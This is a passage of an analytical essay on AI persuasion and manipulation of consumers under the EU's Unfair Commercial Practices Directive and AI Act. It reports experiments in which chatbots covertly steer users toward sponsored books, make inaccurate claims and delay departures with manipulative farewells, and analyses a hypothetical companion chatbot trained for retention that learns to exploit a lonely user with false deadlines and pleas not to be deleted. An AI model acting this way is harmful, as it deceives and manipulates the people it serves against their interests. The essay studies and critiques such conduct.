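The largest effects of AI on opinion come from conversations in which the system argues its case openly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants discussed British policies by text without knowing whether their partner was human or AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

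The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote far longer messages and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

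Covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in one experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, or 1 and 21 percentage points respectively on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

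The covert chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. The groups therefore also differed in how much argument they received, so the result does not show that secrecy itself weakens persuasion. Still, in real life people can avoid a chatbot that lectures them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared outside them. That may well be true of politics, where polls and election results are public, but a company's private test of a cancellation message would leave no such public evidence.

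### What carries over to buying

The experiments on political persuasion show that AI can be very persuasive without exploiting anyone's weaknesses, so a large effect does not prove manipulation. An authority still has to examine how the system persuaded people. The finding about false claims probably also applies to claims about products, because if people cannot spot an invented fact about immigration policy, there is little reason to think they will spot one about a product.

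The size of the effects is harder to transfer to consumer purchases. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found sizable effects on political behaviour. But effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and information-dense conversations worked less well for prompting action. We therefore cannot predict an increase in sales from a ten-point shift in opinion.

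The last of four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested charitable giving, which is closer to commerce than political opinion is. People could give away part of a £1 bonus after talking to either an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. That would be a serious limitation for a political campaign, which needs opinions to last until election day, but less so for a shop, whose customers need to stay convinced only until they pay.

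The weak result for covert political persuasion does not mean that covert selling is also weak. Velez and colleagues' chatbot worked against opinions that people already held, on a subject that came up only occasionally. Someone who asks a shopping assistant for a novel has raised the subject herself and often has no firm preference. That may be why Salvi and colleagues' chatbot still steered so many people when instructed to hide what it was doing.

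### How much personalisation adds

Suppose that 5 in 100 people buy a product with no sales message, 10 buy after a good general message, and 11 buy after the same message tailored to them. The tailored message adds six sales, but only one of them comes from the tailoring. The full increase of six would matter to an authority judging the whole practice, while a lawmaker deciding whether to restrict profiling would want to know the effect of the tailoring alone. An experiment that compares tailored messages with no message cannot measure that effect.

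Studies that isolate the effect of tailoring disagree. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sandra Matz and colleagues, which found that AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, which found only small effects. The results may differ partly because the teams counted different things as personalisation, such as matching a message to a personality type or using someone's age or voting record.

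The evidence on personalisation in shopping is suggestive at best. Salvi and colleagues found that their chatbot personalised its descriptions of sponsored books far more often than its descriptions of other books, and that users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when it did this more. But the researchers did not control when the chatbot personalised, so personalisation may not have caused those choices. A reader who talks at length about her tastes gives the chatbot more details to use and may also be easier to please. However, personalisation might be more effective for a real advertiser, who could match products to people, whereas the researchers chose the sponsored books at random.

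In the farewell experiments, chatbots delayed participants' departure without personalising their messages. Every participant in a group received the same sentence from a chatbot they had started using minutes earlier. None of these experiments compared a system that spends months learning one person's weaknesses with an equally skilled system that does not, so the central claim about hypernudges remains untested.

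Averages could also hide the cases that matter most. If a message tailored to loneliness kept 30 more in every 100 very lonely subscribers from cancelling but had no effect on anyone else, and very lonely people made up 2% of those who try to cancel, the average effect would be 0.6 percentage points. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would be far too small to detect that. To find the effect, researchers would have to recruit very lonely people on purpose and then try to exploit their loneliness, which an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse.

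## Unfair influence under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

Authorities that want to stop a manipulative sales practice often turn first to the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (UCPD, 2005). It has no rules specific to AI, but it covers almost everything a business does to sell to consumers. Courts and authorities can order a trader to stop a practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader meant any harm, but they usually need evidence that the practice changes consumers' decisions or is likely to.

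### Which practices and decisions count

A commercial practice is anything a trader does, omits or communicates that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". Products include digital services, and the directive applies before, during and after the sale. A message meant to keep a subscriber from cancelling is therefore a commercial practice, whether a copywriter or a language model wrote it. The directive does not cover a political party's chatbot that canvasses for votes, because the party is not selling anything.

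The practice must also affect a transactional decision. The definition includes decisions not to act, so giving up on cancelling a subscription is a transactional decision. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended the term to decisions directly related to a purchase, such as whether to enter a shop.

It is less clear whether staying on an app for ten more minutes is a transactional decision. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD treats continuing to scroll through a feed as one, and *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (Esposito and Ferreira, 2024) relies on a similarly broad reading. That reading makes most sense for an app that sells advertising, since each extra minute brings in money. It is harder to apply to a companion app with a flat monthly fee, where a longer chat uses computing power and earns the company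 nothing directly. The farewell experiments mostly measured how long people stayed, so their legal value depends partly on whether staying longer counts as a transactional decision.

Finally, the practice must materially distort the consumer's behaviour or be likely to do so. To materially distort behaviour is to "appreciably impair" the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken.

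### Misleading actions and omissions

A trader can break Article 6, on misleading actions, even with true information if its presentation deceives people about matters such as the price, the product or "the motives for the commercial practice". For example, a shopping assistant might accurately describe a kettle's good points but let the customer believe that it chose the kettle on merit, when the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. Article 7 covers misleading omissions, such as leaving out information that a consumer needs or failing to reveal that a message is commercial. A practice breaches either article only if it is likely to change the decision of the average consumer, defined as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

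This requirement creates a problem for omission cases. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels produced no statistically significant fall in the share of people who chose a sponsored book. A trader with an undisclosed sales chatbot could cite that result to argue that the lack of a warning did not cause consumers' choices.

Esposito and Ferreira similarly argue that better information would not change how people use addictive apps, so the rules on misleading practices do not fit well. They turn instead to the ban on aggressive practices.

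### Aggressive practices and undue influence

Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, and so changes or is likely to change her decision. Undue influence means "exploiting a position of power" over the consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening physical force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

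Article 9 lists factors for courts to consider, including timing, persistence, threatening language and disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract. Another is the trader's knowing exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". The funeral director's remark to the widower fits this description quite well, but the midnight burger coupon probably does not, because breaking a diet is not a grave misfortune.

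Scholars disagree about whether the consumer has to notice the pressure. Esposito and Ferreira quote Philipp Hacker's view that "one cannot be pressured without noticing it". If he is right, the most covert kinds of influence could not count as aggressive, and an authority would have to show that they were misleading. Esposito and Ferreira reply that people can notice pressure without understanding how it works, as when a limited-time offer makes them hurry. That reply works for the limited-time offer, but not for a feed whose user notices nothing. For such cases, they rely on the directive's purpose and on the CJEU's tendency to prefer the interpretation that better protects consumers.

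A further difficulty with AI is that a model may learn by itself that lonely people respond to certain messages, without any of the trader's employees knowing. Esposito and Ferreira argue that the trader's state of mind is irrelevant, because the CJEU has not examined it in its cases on aggressive practices. In *Orange Polska* (2019), for example, the Court asked whether the conduct of a trader or its courier put pressure on the consumer, for instance by making her uncomfortable or confusing her thinking. This argument fits awkwardly with Article 9, which mentions the trader's awareness, though only in one of several factors. In any case, a company would struggle to claim ignorance if its own system had recorded that a customer was lonely after eleven at night.

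### The general clause and the blacklist

A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive can still be unfair under the general clause in Article 5 if it is contrary to professional diligence and likely to materially distort consumers' behaviour. Professional diligence is the "special skill and care" that people can reasonably expect from a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith.

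A common practice is not necessarily honest. One companion app in De Freitas and colleagues' test produced no manipulative farewells, which suggests a careful developer can avoid them. A company might also fall short of professional diligence if it rewards a model for keeping subscribers and never checks what the model then writes.

The blacklist in Annex I requires no evidence about effects, so an authority with a choice would normally start there. Several of its entries can apply to AI systems:

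- Traders may not falsely claim that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the consumer.
- Traders that provide search results may not hide the fact that someone paid for a product's higher position.
- Advertisements may not directly urge children to buy.

Another entry on the Directive's list of banned practices forbids a trader from telling consumers explicitly that its job or livelihood is at risk if they do not buy. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to delete it makes a similar appeal to pity. But a chatbot has no job or livelihood, and courts cannot extend the entry to such pleas by analogy because the CJEU treats the list as exhaustive.

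### Compass Banca and the average consumer

The Italian bank Compass Banca sold personal loans alongside insurance policies that covered risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse the insurance, but the bank gave them both contracts to sign at the same time. The Italian competition authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, concluded that many customers saw the two as a single offer. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. The bank refused, and in 2019 the AGCM fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

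On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect research on bounded rationality, the limits on how well people gather and process information. It also asked whether framing the two products as one offer was aggressive in itself.

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the CJEU kept the established definition of the average consumer but made clear that this consumer is not perfectly rational. "Reasonably well informed" refers to what any consumer can be expected to know, not to the details of a particular deal, which the trader has to supply. A reasonably observant person can also have cognitive biases, and national courts may take them into account. But a risk of bias is not enough without proof that, in the specific circumstances, the practice could influence a reasonable person strongly enough to materially distort their behaviour.

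The bank's practice of offering a loan and insurance together was not on the blacklist and did not in itself amount to pressure, even if it was likely to bias customers. It could still be misleading, and the CJEU left that question to the Italian courts. The judgment also allows an authority that has found a practice unfair to impose a cooling-off period if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective.

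Legal scholars differ on how much the law has changed. Jakubek sees recent CJEU case law as expanding protection against the steering of decisions, though ambiguously. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the judgment a "very cautious adaptation" and expect national courts to diverge on how much proof they require. The blog commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) argues that behavioural evidence alone cannot settle the matter, because judges must also decide how much protection people should have.

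The average consumer is not a statistical concept, so no fixed percentage of affected customers decides a case. If a message in the hypothetical cancellation test keeps 6 in every 100 people from cancelling, the company can argue that the typical customer was unmoved. The authority can reply that a practice which reliably changes that many decisions is likely to distort consumers' behaviour, and that the directive is meant to ensure a high level of protection. *Compass Banca* offers some support for both arguments.

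### When only one person sees the message

If a practice targets a particular group, a court considers how it would affect the average member of that group. The court applies the same test when a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of vulnerable consumers. They must belong to a "clearly identifiable group" that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader must reasonably be able to foresee the effect. For example, if only young children would misunderstand a toy advertisement, a court would judge it from the standpoint of an average young child.

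It is not obvious how to apply either standard to the recipe assistant's message about a man's sick father, because nobody else received it. The Commission's 2021 guidance allows an authority to take the standpoint of the single person who received a highly personalised practice. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary (2022), the guidance also treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", so someone can be vulnerable in one situation and not in another. For example, a trader might show emotional advertisements to a teenager when it detects a low mood, or a lender might target someone because it knows about his money troubles. Under the guidance, such targeting may be undue influence even if the trader did not intend to manipulate anyone.

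Courts do not have to follow the guidance, and its single-person standard is in some tension with *Compass Banca*, in which the CJEU described the average consumer as an objective standard, independent of what a particular person knows. A court could perhaps reconcile the two by asking how the assistant's remark would affect a reasonable person caring for a father after a stroke. The company would then not be responsible for a reaction that nobody could have predicted. The European Commission has said only that it will update the guidance "at a later date".

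### Does profiling make every consumer vulnerable?

Natali Helberger and colleagues proposed a more radical change in a study for the European consumer organisation BEUC (2021). Their argument about digital vulnerability runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone is sometimes easier to influence than usual, for example when tired, lonely or short of money.
2. Profiling allows traders to detect such moments in almost anyone, and sometimes to create them.
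3. Traders also control what people see on the screen and can act at the right moment, while consumers cannot see what traders know about them.
4. The law should give extra protection to people who are especially open to a practice in ways that a trader can foresee.

On this argument, everyone whom traders profile should receive the protection that the law now reserves for vulnerable consumers.

The obvious objection to treating every online consumer as vulnerable is that the category would lose its function. The law gives children extra protection because most customers do not need it. If every adult who shops online is also vulnerable, courts must either hold traders to a child's standard in all their dealings or create another category for children. The argument for treating everyone as vulnerable also assumes that traders who can detect a weakness can exploit it effectively, which experiments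 on personalisation do not yet justify.

A narrower version of the argument avoids most of these problems. The directive refers to people who are vulnerable "to the practice", so a court could ask whether a particular system used a particular weakness, without treating everyone as vulnerable all the time. Esposito and Ferreira would instead recognise that the average consumer has weaknesses that digital services can exploit, which would preserve a separate standard for children. *Compass Banca* leaves room for this approach but requires evidence that the weakness made a difference.

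### The case against addictive design

Esposito and Ferreira apply their approach to "hyper-engaging dark patterns", hypernudges that make people spend more time on a service. They draw on the Hook Model, a marketing framework for building habits. A trigger such as a notification brings the user to the app, where the reward varies from many likes to none. Anticipating a reward motivates people more than receiving it, so they keep checking. As they add posts and gather followers, they have more to lose by leaving. An algorithm also adjusts the content according to what has held their attention before.

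Esposito and Ferreira argue that these mechanisms affect the average consumer because they work on human brains in general. They regard the platform's use of these mechanisms as undue influence over how often and how long people use the service. If a court disagrees, they would rely on the general clause, since a trader acting in good faith would respect users' autonomy. On their reading, the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces excludes practices that the UCPD already covers, which makes the UCPD particularly important here.

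The evidence does not fully support such a general claim. Esposito and Ferreira cite a review of research on adolescents and social media, in which person-specific studies found negative effects on the wellbeing of about 10% to 15%, positive effects for a similar share, and little or no effect for most. However, wellbeing is not the legal test, and a person can spend longer on an app than she otherwise would without becoming less happy. Esposito and Ferreira acknowledge that the law offers little guidance on how to use such research to establish material distortion.

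*Compass Banca*, decided after Esposito and Ferreira's article, makes their argument harder to sustain. The CJEU held that a practice likely to create a bias does not necessarily involve pressure, and it required proof about specific circumstances, whereas Esposito and Ferreira analyse an idealised app. However, the case concerned two contracts offered together. An app that sends notifications for months is different, particularly because Article 9 lists persistence as a factor. An authority would have a better chance against a specific app if internal tests showed that its design kept people from leaving.

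### National cases

The AGCM adopted part of this theory in March 2024, when it fined three TikTok companies a total of €10 million. The case began with the "French scar" challenge, in which teenagers pinched their cheeks to leave a bruise. The AGCM found that TikTok had failed to control content that could harm minors and vulnerable people. It also found that the recommender system, which profiled users to select videos, unduly influenced them to use the platform more. Because the fine covered both failings, it is unclear whether the recommender system alone would have justified one.

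In May 2024, the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games €1.125 million over its game Fortnite. Some countdown timers in the game's shop were misleading because items remained available after the time ran out. The authority also objected to phrases such as "Get it now", which directly urged children to buy. The authority could decide this conventional dark-pattern case without knowing how a system had profiled the players.

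The AGCM has also applied the UCPD to a language model. In June 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent information. It had closed the case without a fine by January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. The case concerned missing information, which the UCPD handles more easily than persuasion. None of these three decisions concerned a system that adapted a sales conversation to one customer's weakness.

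### Gaps, costs and the burden of proof

In October 2024 the Commission published its Fitness Check on digital fairness, an evaluation of the UCPD and two other consumer directives. It estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, or a little under €18 per resident. It also estimated that complying with the three directives costs businesses at most €737 million a year. The €7.9 billion covers many kinds of practice, so it is weak evidence of how much harm AI causes.

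The Fitness Check found the existing rules only partly effective online. It identified problems including dark patterns, addictive design, personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Some of these practices may already be unlawful under the directive's general tests, but without specific rules the parties have to argue each case separately. Jakubek points out that this uncertainty burdens businesses as well as consumers, because companies cannot easily tell which designs are lawful.

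The Fitness Check also considered the burden of proof, which is particularly hard to meet when only the trader knows how its system works. Article 12 lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove its factual claims. An authority could, for example, require proof that a discount really ends in ten minutes. But the trader has no general duty under Article 12 to prove that its system does not distort consumers' decisions.

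The burden of proof is otherwise mainly a matter for national law. In *Compass Banca*, the Council of State asked about shifting it to the trader, but the CJEU did not need to answer. Esposito and Ferreira would welcome such a shift in digital markets but think that earlier CJEU case law prevents it. BEUC asked lawmakers in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) to adjust the burden in consumers' favour, and they could do so in the proposed DFA.

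### The companion chatbot's reply

When a lonely user tries to cancel her companion chatbot subscription, the chatbot's reply is clearly a commercial practice, and her choice to keep or end the subscription is a transactional decision. An order to stop the practice does not require that an employee wrote the message or intended to exploit her loneliness.

The ten-minute discount is the easiest part of the case. If the company would offer the same discount the next day, the deadline is false and probably falls under the blacklist, provided the aim was to hurry her. The authority could ask the company to prove that the deadline was real, and would not need to show that the message changed anyone's mind.

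Even if the deadline is genuine, the statement that the chatbot will miss the user might be misleading if the company has marketed its product as having feelings. But an average adult who knows she is using software may not be deceived, and an authority would have to show that the false belief was likely to affect her decision.

Undue influence fits the facts better. The company has power over her because it has a record of her moods and controls the cancellation process. It also sent the message late at night, when its data showed that she was likely to be lonely. But ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough for Article 9, and a single message is weak evidence of pressure if she can still cancel with one tap. The case is much stronger if the chatbot keeps replying instead of processing her cancellation.

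The choice of benchmark could decide a close case. A court might consider the average subscriber, the average subscriber who is lonely at night, or, following the 2021 guidance, this woman in particular. If she were 14, her age would make the vulnerable consumer standard easier to apply. The AI Act might also be relevant, but its ban on manipulation separately requires significant harm.

The authority's best evidence would be the company's own records, including what it rewarded in training and how many people cancelled with and without the message. A result like the hypothetical 60 extra subscribers per 1,000 would help show that the message was likely to affect decisions. The directive also requires countries to provide remedies for consumers harmed by unfair practices, such as compensation or ending the contract, but the woman would struggle to prove her own case from the company's averages.

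## Prohibited manipulation under the AI Act

The UCPD covers only dealings between traders and consumers. The AI Act's bans on manipulation also apply to a political party's chatbot or an employer's software, because they bind anyone who supplies an AI system in the EU or uses one professionally. But unlike the UCPD, the bans require significant harm, and most consumer cases will probably fail to meet that requirement.

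Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. Both apply to providers, which put an AI system on the market under their own name, and to deployers, which use one in their work. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of the bans. In it, the European Commission advises a narrow reading, partly because a breach of Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

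### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

An authority has to establish four things:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
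4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, as when a video shows an image too briefly for viewers to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. A language model's accidental falsehoods may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users about them, has added safeguards and does not intend the system for sensitive areas such as health.

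Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. If an AI system made the funeral director's remark, the ban could apply even though the widower saw what the system was doing.

The central words of the third condition come from the UCPD, and the Commission interprets them using case law on that directive. In the Commission's view, a likely effect is enough, although Article 5(1)(a) refers to "causing" people to take a decision. An authority would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, but could consider the effect on one particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. Assessing the effect on one person has a firmer basis here than under the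 UCPD, because Article 5(1)(a) refers to the behaviour of "a person".

### Techniques that a system learns by itself

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but a model can learn to respond to departing subscribers with pleas to stay even if nobody at the company intended this.

The European Commission considers that the ban covers systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it. It says a system can learn to manipulate from manipulative text in its training data or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its replies. Manipulative replies can earn high ratings. The Future of Privacy Forum also concludes, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate.

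The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It does not explain how to distinguish an incidental technique from a learned one. A sensible test would be whether the training rewarded the manipulation's result. If a general assistant once makes a user feel guilty while helping her draft a letter, that is probably incidental. If a company rewards a companion chatbot for keeping subscribers, and pleading keeps them, the training has selected for pleading.

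Without this broad reading, a company could escape the ban by never checking what its model had learned. But the reading stretches the meaning of "purposefully", and a company facing a large fine would surely quote the Commission's advice to interpret the bans narrowly. An authority might be safer relying on deception where it can, because the Commission does not require deceptive techniques to be purposeful, although the grammar of Article 5(1)(a) leaves some room to dispute that too.

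### Persuasion and ordinary advertising

The European Commission regards persuasion as open about its aims and respectful of a person's own judgement. It may appeal to emotion, but it also involves accurate information. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. A system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to support them better, is therefore using persuasion. A system that secretly infers their emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them.

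The Commission sets a demanding standard for persuasion. It describes persuasion as aligning the interests of both parties, which much honest salesmanship does not do, and few advertisements explain the aims of the system that selected their audience. If everything short of this standard were manipulation, ordinary marketing would escape the ban mainly because it rarely does serious harm.

The recitals in the AI Act's preamble explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the applicable law do not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation. For example, an advertisement for a beach holiday is not suspect merely because an AI system chose who would see it.

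The recital covers advertising only if it complies with the law. If the holiday advertisement gives a false price, it breaches consumer law and the advertiser can no longer rely on the recital. The authority would still have to prove every condition of Article 5, including the harm.

### What counts as significant harm

The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To judge whether harm is significant, it considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether smaller harms add up over time.

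One of its examples is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider has not taken suitable precautions and someone could foreseeably have a heart attack, even though the provider meant to improve people's health. Another is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent, which could lead to harm such as suicidal behaviour. A companion app that is merely engaging falls outside the ban if it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking also falls outside the ban, because the benefits to their health outweigh some temporary discomfort.

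Responsibility depends partly on whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The Commission would not hold a provider responsible if a user became depressed because of events in her life that the provider knew nothing about. Providers of companion apps would find this defence harder to use than most other providers, because users regularly tell the apps about such events.

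### Age, disability and economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability resulting from a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The system must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. The provision does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and the authority does not have to show separately that the system appreciably impaired an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these people's vulnerabilities already make such decisions harder for them.

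Age covers both children and older people. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance. The Commission also warns about products that foster unhealthy emotional attachment in children.

The economic category includes people in extreme poverty and can extend to those who are over-indebted or temporarily unemployed. A lender that uses an algorithm to target desperate people in poor neighbourhoods with predatory loans could therefore break the ban. The ban is less certain to cover the loan advertisement that appears three days before payday, because a customer with unmanageable debts could fall within the category, but someone who is merely short of cash until payday might not.

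The Commission does not consider loneliness a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can feel lonely and it is not the kind of social or economic situation the Act means. The provision therefore gives little support to the theory of digital vulnerability, according to which almost anyone can be vulnerable online. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

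### Small losses and the role of consumer law

The main criticism of the two bans is that the harm condition leaves out most of what commercial manipulation does, which is to take a little money from a lot of people. Suppose that 100,000 subscribers a year try to cancel a companion app, and that a manipulative message keeps 60 in every 1,000 of them for another four months at €15 a month. The company gains

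100,000 × 0.06 × 4 × €15 = €360,000.

Each of the 6,000 people affected loses €60. The European Commission treats the number of victims as relevant, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be "material and significant". On that approach, 6,000 losses of €60 probably do not together count as a significant harm.

Salvi and colleagues' book experiment shows the same gap. An authority could reasonably argue that their covertly persuasive chatbot met the first three conditions of Article 5(1)(a), but could hardly argue that a cheap book caused significant harm.

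The reply to this criticism is that consumer law already covers small losses. Pappalardo (2025) points out in *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* that a trader's misleading or aggressive practice is unlawful under the UCPD even if it does no significant harm. The table compares the conditions.

| Condition | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | UCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
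| Who must comply | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Traders dealing with consumers |
| Conduct | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair practice |
| Behaviour affected | Any decision | Any behaviour | Transactional decisions |
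| Distortion | Objective or effect, with appreciable impairment of an informed decision | Objective or effect | Actual or likely effect; no proof needed for blacklisted practices |
| Harm | Significant, or reasonably likely to be | Significant, or reasonably likely to be | None required |

The reply works for the €60 subscribers, since keeping a subscription is a transactional decision, but it is weaker where nobody is selling anything. If a campaign's chatbot manipulates people into staying at home on election day, the UCPD does not apply, and it is unclear whether a lost vote is a significant harm to anyone. Consumer law is also directed at the trader, whereas the AI Act can apply to the company that built a manipulative system and sold it to a hundred traders. If the harm is too small for Article 5, an authority may have to pursue those traders one by one.

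Leiser, writing about a late draft of the Act, hoped it would cover manipulation in a system's underlying architecture, but called for more precise definitions and broader protection. The final text does cover such manipulation, because it applies to techniques of any kind, including those that don't appear on a screen. However, the harm condition limits the prohibition to serious cases.

Some conduct can breach both laws. Pappalardo's example is a practice that costs the victim little money but seriously damages her physical or mental health.

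### The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. An authority does not have to prove manipulation or harm to establish a breach. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

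The duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI works well against a chatbot that poses as a human, but not against one whose commercial aim is hidden. The European Commission accepts that people may be deceived or manipulated even when they have been told, and that Article 5 can still apply if its other conditions are met.

Article 50 also requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell people when the systems are being used on them. But the Act defines these systems as ones that work from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The duty could therefore cover a companion app that analyses a user's voice for signs of sadness, but it would not cover one that infers sadness from typed messages.

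### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

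The Code's chapter on safety and security lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always examine. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of human control over AI. Harmful manipulation here means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

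A signatory must set out in advance what level of risk it would accept. Before releasing a model, it has to work out how someone could use the model to manipulate people, test the model's ability to do so, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It must report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, keep watching for problems after release, and report serious incidents. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind are an example of testing that can inform such a judgement.

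This approach can catch a problem before a model is released, whereas consumer authorities usually act after customers have complained. However, each company largely chooses its own threshold, and the Code addresses manipulation on a much larger scale than a dishonest cancellation message. A model could pass every test and still power an app that exploits lonely subscribers. The Code also has limited legal effect. Lawmakers confirmed in 2026 that signing it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

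### Dates, amendments and enforcement

The two bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's rules on fines for breaking them since August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that duties for general-purpose models also began in August 2025, but that the Commission has been able to investigate and fine their providers only since 2 August 2026. Article 50 began to apply on the same day.

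*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Articles 5(1)(a), 5(1)(b) and 50(1) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and these took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers of older systems had until the same date to start adding the machine-readable marks that Article 50(2) requires on AI-generated content.

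The more important change for manipulation is who enforces the Act. With some exceptions, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a start-up builds a companion app on another company's model, a national authority remains responsible. The AI Office can order companies to preserve their records and explain how their systems work. That could help it find out what behaviour a company rewarded in training, which outsiders can rarely discover.

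No authority appears to have issued a decision or fine under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) so far. A few websites claim that there have been fines under Article 5, but they cite no decision. The lack of cases may be partly because many member states were slow to set up enforcement. They had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 in March 2026. An authority that can choose between the AI Act and the UCPD also has good reason to prefer the UCPD, under which it would not have to show harm.

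### The companion chatbot under the AI Act

The company that offers the companion chatbot is a provider under the Act, so the first condition of Article 5(1)(a) is easy to meet. If the ten-minute deadline is false, it is a deceptive technique. The line about missing the user could be purposefully manipulative under the Commission's interpretation, because the company rewarded the system for retaining subscribers and the system learned to use her loneliness.

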